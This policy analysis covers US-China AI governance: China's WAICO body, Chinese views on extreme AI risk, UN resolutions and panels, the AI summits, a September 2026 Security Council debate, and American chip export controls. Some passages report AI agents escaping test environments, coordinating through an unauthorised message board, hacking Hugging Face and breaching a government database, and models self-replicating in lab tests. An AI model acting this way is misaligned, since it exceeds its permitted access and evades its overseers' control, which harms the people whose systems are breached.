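WAICO's supporters present it as a service to countries that have missed out on the AI boom. Computing power is indeed unequally distributed. The United States has about 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to UN panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. When the UN consulted governments, companies and civil society before its Global Dialogue in July, governments were the only group to put help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), adds that developing countries are badly under-represented in decisions about AI and that governance is fragmented.

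Chinese President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

The training is modest for the number of countries involved. A thousand places a year is about 27 for each WAICO member other than China, and fewer if developing countries outside WAICO also take part. That could still help a small government with few AI specialists. But the promises are China's own, and it could keep them all without WAICO, so they aren't evidence that the organization itself has money to spend.

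Chinese diplomats also describe WAICO as a complement to the United Nations. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said so at the UN in September 2025, and Sun calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative. Guterres has proposed a global AI fund that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing, similar to what WAICO aims to provide. The two could divide the work, for example with the fund buying computing time and WAICO training people to use it.

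Guterres's remark is weaker support than it may seem, because he connected WAICO to a Chinese policy and did not address how it should relate to the UN. In the 2023 Initiative, China wanted to discuss a new institution within the UN, where every country has a seat. It then founded one outside the UN, which it hosts and for which it wrote the first proposal. China answers that it invited others to help with the design. At the 2025 conference, Ma welcomed other countries to take part from the beginning.

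Critics see WAICO as a rival that will spread Chinese standards and products. Tanner and colleagues write that China wants to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. Graylin and colleagues describe a competitive interpretation in which WAICO is a way for China to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding.

If WAICO's members adopted a common standard for hospital AI based on systems that Chinese companies already sell, those companies could supply all 38 countries with little extra work, while an American or French competitor would have to redesign its product. The American exports programme follows the same logic but relies on what customers buy, whereas WAICO could write its standards into government decisions.

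Most of the evidence for this interpretation concerns what WAICO could do. It has a mandate to harmonise standards but has not yet published any, so nobody can say whether its standards will favour Chinese firms. The UN's weakness gives WAICO another opportunity. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, according to Tanner and colleagues. If member states don't renew that mandate, WAICO could be the only permanent intergovernmental forum devoted to AI that many developing countries belong to.

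Beijing replies that the real danger of domination comes from elsewhere. Sun warned against letting "individual countries and a small number of enterprises" monopolise AI resources, and Guo said that China would welcome more members. Open membership only partly answers the critics, because others will already have set the rules by the time late members join.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society's account of WAICO, thinks the critics are right about China's intentions, but he agrees with those who expect WAICO to complement the UN in practice. He recommends that Western countries seek observer status and send experts to work on testing standards, because staying away would leave this work to China. This seems sensible as long as observers can influence the standards. If they can only watch, their presence would mainly add to WAICO's prestige. WAICO's first work programme should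 show which activities it funds, and therefore which interpretation fits best.

### How seriously Beijing takes extreme risks

Chinese leaders do speak about AI's dangers. At the 2026 conference, Xi said that AI must remain "under human control at all times" and told his audience to take all its risks seriously. Graylin and colleagues report that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". At the Security Council in September 2025, Ma warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons and of terrorists misusing AI. Sun noted in August 2026 that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure.

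Some Chinese experts go further. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former university president, told the 2025 conference that once AI runs its own training, it could develop in ways humans cannot predict or control. Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that helps write AI standards. Yu warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

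Li Yan, of a national security think tank, warned in a 2025 interview about losing control of AI and about great powers misjudging each other. Li also accused the United States of trying to contain China, so the warning was probably not meant to please Americans. In *Science*, a group that included the lead drafters of two proposed Chinese AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek urged a "more cautious approach" to frontier models because open-source systems could be misused.

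Chinese laboratories are also studying these dangers. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab put AI agents in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in demand on a server or a cut in the agent's own computing resources. Concordia AI reports that more than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency to replicate without control. Because the situations encouraged copying, the results don't show how often the models would do it in ordinary use.

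People disagree about whether this reflects state policy. Concordia AI sees signs of official support. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, on AI three months before the speech. A government planner confirmed that China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes was set up with state backing. In 2025, the Shanghai conference held a main session on safety for the first time.

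The Asia Society's visitors found much less concern in 2026 among the people who write and follow the rules. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, such as keeping chatbots away from politically sensitive topics. They said weapons of mass destruction received little attention. Loss of control was largely absent from companies' priorities, although some safety institutes were paying more attention to it. Part of the confusion arises because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese standard for AI emergencies supports the contacts' account. It gives mass misinformation that threatens national security as its example of the gravest incident, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

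Neither body of evidence is conclusive. Zheng, a scientist who worries about loss of control, spoke to the Politburo, but neither what Zheng said nor whether its members agreed is public. Concordia AI works with the Shanghai AI Lab and wants China to take frontier risks seriously, so it may be inclined to notice encouraging signs. Graylin relies on private conversations, some with people at companies who argued that American chip controls make their companies less safe by leaving them too little computing power for tests, a claim that would benefit them if Washington believed it.

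The two accounts are also mostly about different people. Concordia AI follows leaders' speeches and prominent scholars, while Graylin spoke to companies and people who know the regulators. Both could be right if the leadership permits and even repeats the warnings but has not yet turned them into duties for companies. It would then be wrong to call concern about extreme risks a fringe view, or to treat Xi's words as requirements for Chinese developers.

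Sun's remark about critical infrastructure suggests that new abilities can change what officials talk about, as Gewirtz's view of the Communist Party would predict.

Graylin expects China, for now, to be less receptive to proposals about loss of control than to joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Several of his Chinese contacts brought up, unprompted, an international standard for testing the safety of models, similar to what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Such a standard would have to leave out political content, because the United States would be unlikely to accept a test that fails a model for criticising the Communist Party.

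## The United Nations and the AI summits: where the two governments vote and sign

The United States and China have often endorsed the same texts on AI. In 2024 each led a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, and each co-sponsored the other's. This agreement required little of either government, because Assembly resolutions are not legally binding.

### Two resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly adopted the Biden administration's text, resolution 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which in practice means testing systems before and after release, protecting personal data and giving people a way to report faults. It also emphasizes human rights, and calls on states to stop using AI systems that can't be operated in line with human rights law. In *AI presents significant opportunities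 to support international peace and security*, a British statement to the Security Council that December, Kariuki credited the United States with leadership for this first Assembly resolution on AI.

China's resolution, 78/311, passed on 1 July 2024, also without a vote and with more than 140 co-sponsors. It concerns capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. It encourages richer countries to share training, research and technology with poorer ones, and calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Beijing can read that last phrase as a criticism of American chip controls. Washington could accept it because the resolution doesn't mention the controls, and governments that restrict exports on security grounds usually deny that they are discriminating.

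Both resolutions cover only civilian AI, and neither created a body to check what anyone does. A health ministry could use the American one to draw up rules on patient data, or the Chinese one to ask for help training its staff. But both leave out the dangers that most worry safety researchers, so they would be little help to a government deciding how to respond to a model that can help design a pathogen.

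China went slightly further that September, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a capacity-building plan at a UN summit. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the plan supports joint risk assessments and "interoperable" assessment frameworks, meaning ones that let countries use each other's results.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The same UN summit adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised to set up two bodies on AI. The Assembly created them in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, again without a vote.

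The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that companies, researchers and civil society also attend. Its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. Neither covers military AI or can inspect a laboratory or demand information from a company.

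The governments split in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while China, Russia and America's main allies in Europe and Asia voted yes. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. China argues for such bodies on the grounds that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, a position its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated to the Security Council in November (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)).

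The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel could lead to than as an objection to the panel itself, which isn't allowed to recommend policy. Governments set up the UN's climate science panel in 1988 and agreed on a climate treaty four years later. An administration that wants to avoid any move toward global rules therefore has a reason to oppose a scientific panel too. But voting no didn't stop the panel, and the United States lost some of its influence over how the panel develops.

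In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from Canada, Ethiopia, India, Iran and Israel, among other countries. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, and documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. The panel also argues that poorer countries lack both access to AI and influence over how it develops.

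The panel can publish shorter briefs between its yearly reports, and this has already proved useful. In September 2026 it described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Two months is quick for the UN, but the panel still depends on what companies and their victims disclose. Experts at the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained that outsiders can see little of how frontier laboratories manage risk internally.

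The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Its four themes were AI's opportunities, the gap between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights and oversight. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Union asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

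The Geneva meeting therefore produced a scientific report, a list of proposals and a date for the next session, but no commitments. Several of the Brookings participants still saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. One suggested that the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions. The group doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

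### Four summits

A second series of meetings began outside the UN in November 2023, when Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of frontier models. Other countries have hosted a summit every year since. The summit declarations are all voluntary.

| Summit | What governments declared on severe risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident | Signed | Signed |
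| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would work on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | The declaration noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and added nothing on catastrophic risk | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust; the declaration made no commitments on catastrophic risk | Signed | Signed |

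Bletchley is the only summit at which both governments endorsed a warning that AI could cause catastrophe. It also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose expert panel formed after the meeting (Wiggin, *International AI Safety Report published*).

The Seoul statement was more specific because it dealt with thresholds, the points at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards. The Chinese government did not sign it, though one Chinese company, Zhipu, joined 15 others in promising not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks within limits. Beijing's decision may have had little to do with thresholds. The leaders' session on the first day was for a small group made up mostly of American allies, which gave China a reason to distance itself from the whole event.

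By the Paris summit, the positions had reversed. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments, and the United States refused to sign a text about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain didn't sign either, partly because it thought the declaration contained too little on national security. China signed, but the text committed its signatories to almost nothing on severe risks and matched what China already said about sharing AI's benefits, so signing it doesn't show that Beijing had become more interested in safety than Washington.

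The United States rejoined the signatories in New Delhi, where 86 countries signed the declaration. Michael Kratsios told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration relied on voluntary projects and gave no institution any authority. The United States and China had again signed the same declaration, but its warning about danger was much weaker than the one they had signed in 2023, even though the models had become far more capable.

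### The Security Council debate of 23 September 2026

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Trump took the opposite position. He rejected a "globalist scheme" and, in the same speech, said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

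France, which chaired the Security Council that month, called a meeting on AI for the next day. It was the first Council meeting on AI to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Britain had called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. A third followed in September 2025. Because the Council deals with threats to international peace, France had to explain why the subject belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses, especially in biology, chemistry and hacking.

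Several incidents strengthened France's case. Stanciuc (2026) recalls in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days during the July attack, and that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models reaching outside systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

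Four outsiders briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of their requests:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
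- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. He also asked for fast incident reports and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of power grids and similar systems could share newly found weaknesses.
- Amodei wanted every country to use the same tests for misuse and loss of control, in addition to his sequence of small agreements, verification and an alert system.
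- Delangue suggested that companies should have to publish full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

All four wanted better information about incidents, and the American and Chinese governments agreed on something similar three days later. They disagreed about much else. Amodei and Altman run companies that keep their best models closed, while Delangue warned that the greatest danger was an "asymmetry" of power between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," said Bengio, disputing the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice.

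Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that laboratories in San Francisco can't make the most important decisions alone. Bengio supports stricter oversight, and his support isn't explained by the suspicion that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. An incident system would also cost a small developer far less than a licensing system would.

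No Chinese developer was among the speakers. The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026) had reported the day before that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, had been invited, but Xinhua's Chinese-language account names only the four speakers. The Council heard what two leading American laboratories would accept, but nothing comparable from their Chinese competitors.

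#### Pakistan's warning

Among countries without frontier models, Pakistan made the most direct challenge to the safety agenda. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that safety must not become "denial of technology". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few countries set the pace at the frontier and use restrictions to hold others back, existing inequalities will grow and safety will have become a strategy of exclusion. Dar also argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, the decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

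Dar supported safety rules, asking for guardrails, human control over the design of AI systems, and limits on the speed and nature of their future capabilities. He also wanted confidence-building measures between armed forces, which matter to a nuclear-armed country that borders a nuclear-armed rival.

His warning applies most clearly to chip controls and to any licensing system that only rich companies could afford. It is a weak objection to shared incident reports, which take nothing away from anyone. It applies to China as well as the United States, although Pakistan helped found WAICO. If Washington and Beijing agreed privately on who may build what, two governments would be deciding a question that Dar wanted settled in UN forums open to every country.

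#### The American and Chinese statements

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing its development or placing it under a new system of global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits, which is also how the government promotes its exports programme. A year earlier he had told the Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

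Fu first said that every country has the right to choose AI products according to its own needs and the market. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides, arguing that these groups would split technical standards and so create new security risks. He then called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and military restraint, with humans always making the final decision. In Xinhua's Chinese text, he also presents WAICO as an open platform while calling the UN the main channel.

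Fu's speech came closer than Kratsios's to what Bengio and the company heads requested, because it included emergency response and a global framework. But it was as general as the Chinese documents of 2023 and 2025. Fu proposed no test, limit or inspection that China itself would accept.

Other members differed on who should write the rules. France wanted governments to write them together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. Russia's position on national authority is closer to the American position than to the French one.

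### Who decides, and what they may discuss

Both governments will sign a text that calls for safe and trustworthy AI, human control or help for poorer countries. They disagree when a text implies that somebody else has authority over them, partly because of the UN's voting rules. The United States has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly and was almost alone in the vote on the panel. China can usually count on many developing countries to vote with it, so it risks less by praising the UN.

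The Security Council can impose binding obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. China has therefore risked little so far by supporting the UN as the main channel for AI governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, but nobody has yet tested this by proposing to inspect Chinese laboratories. The veto also weakens the American case against discussing AI safety in the Council, because no rule made there could bind the United States without its consent.

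The limit to civilian AI makes it easier for governments to agree, but a single incident can involve both civilian AI and the military. If a country's armed forces mistook an escaped commercial AI agent for an attack, the scientific panel could study the escape but not the military response. Governments discuss military AI separately, in talks on autonomous weapons and in other UN debates. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also describes a series of summits on the subject called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Security Council is one of the few places where a government can raise both the civilian and military sides of the problem, as Fu and Dar did.

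Export controls divide the two governments even more. China brings them up whenever the Council discusses technology, though seldom by name. Fu opposed "discriminatory barriers" in December 2024 (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*), and in November 2026 he complained of governments "overstretching the concept of national security". Beijing sees access to chips as part of fair governance, while Washington sees the controls as a matter of national security that no UN body should discuss. To get both signatures on a UN text about dangerous models, a negotiator would have to leave the controls out or describe them so vaguely that neither government would have to change its policy.

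## American controls on AI chips and the Chinese response

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. It has changed the rules many times since. The controls complicate talks on AI safety. Chinese officials cite them as evidence of hostility, while some American strategists see them as the best leverage the United States has.

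### How a chip licence works

AI chips are easier to control than data and models, which can cross a border in seconds, or researchers, who can change jobs. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC and ASML both depend on American technology, so the US government can apply its rules to chips that never pass through the United States.

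The controls have military and competitive purposes. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as limiting China's ability to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons with large AI systems. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says the US government also wants to keep its lead in chips and AI and slow China's progress, which gives Beijing grounds to call the policy economic containment.

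An exporter first calculates a chip's total processing performance, or TPP, to find out whether the chip needs a licence. TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold in the first rule was 4,800.

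Licensing decisions also depend on the destination and the buyer. Under the 2023 rules, CSET expected officials to refuse a licence for an H100 going to China or to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but to approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence for many other American goods. The list covers only the firms and subsidiaries it names. In September 2025 it did not include Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make the fast memory that AI chips need, so the company could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

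Enforcement relies heavily on the sellers. A company breaks the law if it ships a chip knowing that a forbidden user will get it, and one employee's knowledge counts as the company's. But a seller who ships to an apparently honest distributor in Southeast Asia may never learn that the chips went on to Shenzhen. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies verify where their chips are.

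### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rule restricted powerful chips only if they exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed this connection and legally sold otherwise similar chips to China. American officials concluded that these chips could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones, and in October 2023 they removed the connection speed condition.

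The new rule restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was 5.92 or more. Officials probably wanted to stop Chinese developers from replacing a few powerful chips with many smaller modern ones. They also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 and density of 2.9 kept it just outside the controls. It was weak at training, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

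In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of controls on AI chip exports. It gave 18 partner countries unrestricted access to chips, capped the computing power that most others could buy, and shut out China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which stopped the sales. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service says this arrangement may conflict with the Constitution, which forbids federal taxes on exports, and with a statute that bars the Commerce Department from charging for export licences.

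That December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. China's total purchases of a chip can't exceed half the number American customers have received, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

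Chinese companies could still rent access to chips they couldn't buy. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A developer in Beijing could therefore train a model on American chips in Malaysia without having them shipped to China.

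The rule of 16 November 2026 narrows this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, about as much as 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work across sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence.

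The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over its Malaysian competitors. Shopping and social media companies can also keep renting computing power for their recommendation systems.

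Under the combined rules, a Chinese company may get a licence to install tens of thousands of H200 chips in China, while a data centre abroad needs a licence to rent that company computing power equivalent to 760 H200s. One reason for this difference may be that data centres abroad can hold newer chips, which China can't buy at all.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which the Commerce Department issued. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so poor coordination between departments is unlikely to explain why the rule came out just before the Shenzhen meeting.

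### Beijing's response

Chinese companies have bought few of the AI chips that Washington now allows Nvidia to sell them. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about 10 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders" in November.

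In May, Trump explained China's reluctance to buy the chips by saying that the Chinese "want to develop their own". Fudan University blames the American terms more. Because the chips have to pass through the United States for testing, Chinese officials worry that someone could tamper with them or install a backdoor. They also dislike paying Washington a share of the revenue, which could look like accepting its authority over the supply chain. But Beijing also has its own reasons to refuse. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) says that China has itself been restricting imports of American chips, and that the export controls help Beijing by pushing Chinese companies towards Chinese suppliers. Since several of China's largest technology companies were on the list of approved buyers, the reluctance probably comes more from the government than from the companies.

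According to Fudan's figures, Chinese chips made up more than 41% of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. The two figures could both be right, because the first counts chips sold in one country and the second compares total computing power. China can replace Nvidia in many of its own data centres and still have far less capacity than the United States.

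Beijing's most effective countermeasure has been its control over rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply and in 2025 began to require export licences for several of them. That May, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It withdrew the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the rare-earth controls "spooked" the administration into a technology truce, and that it may lose a long-term advantage as a result.

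China also argues that the chip controls contradict American talk of cooperation. Fudan calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. China may mainly want the means to make its own chips, which would explain why Xi asked for looser controls in September while Chinese companies were hardly buying H200s. When China pressed for relief in the trade talks of August 2025, it complained, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025), that the controls hindered Chinese firms from making AI chips, and more H200s would not address that complaint.

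### Whether the controls work

The controls are meant to limit China's computing power and to keep its models behind American ones. The evidence that they work is stronger for the first aim. The United States has about five times as much capacity as China in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and McGuire reports that Chinese companies and officials repeatedly call the controls their biggest constraint. They have a reason to say this when they want the controls eased, but the shortage is real. It is harder to tell how much of the shortage the controls caused, because private investment in AI is also about 23 times higher in the United States, according to Stanford University figures that Fudan cites.

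Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this difference suggests. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public release. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, though it measured open-weight models in general, the best of which are Chinese. Before the May summit, McGuire put China's overall lag at eight months. The estimates use different tests, so the drop from eight months to three doesn't show that China gained five months in half a year. Comparing public models also leaves out the stronger ones that companies have not released.

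If China has a fifth of the computing power and is only a few months behind, either computing power matters less than the controls' designers assumed or Chinese developers have other sources of help. They clearly have some: they rent computing power abroad, some use smuggled chips, and American officials accuse them of distilling American models. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, on the 2023 rule, put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000. That is fewer than the 75,000 H200s that a single approved buyer may now import, but the figure is old and smuggling is hard to measure. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips.

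So the small gap is evidence against the controls as Washington has enforced them, but weaker evidence against controls without these loopholes. McGuire claims that much tighter rules could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. The limit on rented computing will partly test this forecast. If Chinese companies lose that access and their models don't fall further behind over the next year or two, it will be hard to argue that a shortage of computing power is holding them back.

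Critics also say that the controls backfire. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls bought time but argues that they pushed Chinese companies to build an industry beyond American influence. But China wanted self-sufficiency before the controls began. In 2014 it adopted a plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and its purchases of American chipmaking equipment rose from $1.4 billion that year to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers, but Beijing would have supported those suppliers anyway.

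Even people who agree on the length of the delay can disagree about its value. If AI far beyond human ability is a year or two away, a few months could decide who controls it first. If it is decades away, Nvidia's lost sales and the Chinese competitors that grow in its place matter more. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes, as a compromise, rules that would protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping China one generation of chips behind. The number of H200s sold to China would then matter more. If all 10 buyers used their full allowance, China would get 750,000.

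### The "chips for safety" bargain

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its chip controls and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. For example, the United States might allow sales of a newer Nvidia chip if China agreed to test every frontier model for biological misuse before release.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is open to such a trade. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports his argument that the controls are "an act of aggression" and have failed to stop China from building powerful AI, so Washington shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable. If he is right that the controls achieve little, the United States would make a small concession for a real gain in safety. There is also a case for acting soon, because Beijing will concede less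 for American chips as its own improve.

Two Carnegie Endowment researchers who favour talks with China reject the bargain. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says that Washington should refuse it, as it did in 2024. He would limit the talks to extreme risks that both sides have their own reasons to manage, and he thinks this has become more realistic because Chinese laboratories now test for such risks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that a promise made in exchange for American concessions would be worth little, because making advanced AI safe is an unsolved problem that needs sustained effort, and a government that makes the effort only to get something in return will do it badly. He would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted only concessions.

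The timing of delivery is another problem. In the earlier payoff table, China gets 3 from mutual limits and 4 from racing alone. If Washington supplies chips worth 1.5 for as long as China keeps the limits, limiting is worth 4.5, which is better than racing. But if Washington delivers all the chips at the start, China gets 4.5 by limiting and 5.5 by racing, so it still gains by cheating, and the chips would help it race. Rented computing power would suit the bargain better because the owner can cut it off, but Beijing would probably dislike it for the same reason. Fudan says that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply that it considers unstable.

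Neither government has publicly offered this exchange. Chinese diplomats complained about the controls at the 2024 AI talks, and in 2025 Beijing asked for relief as part of a trade deal. In May 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls at the summit. Trump first said the same, then said the subject had come up and that "something could happen". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of the dialogue entirely.

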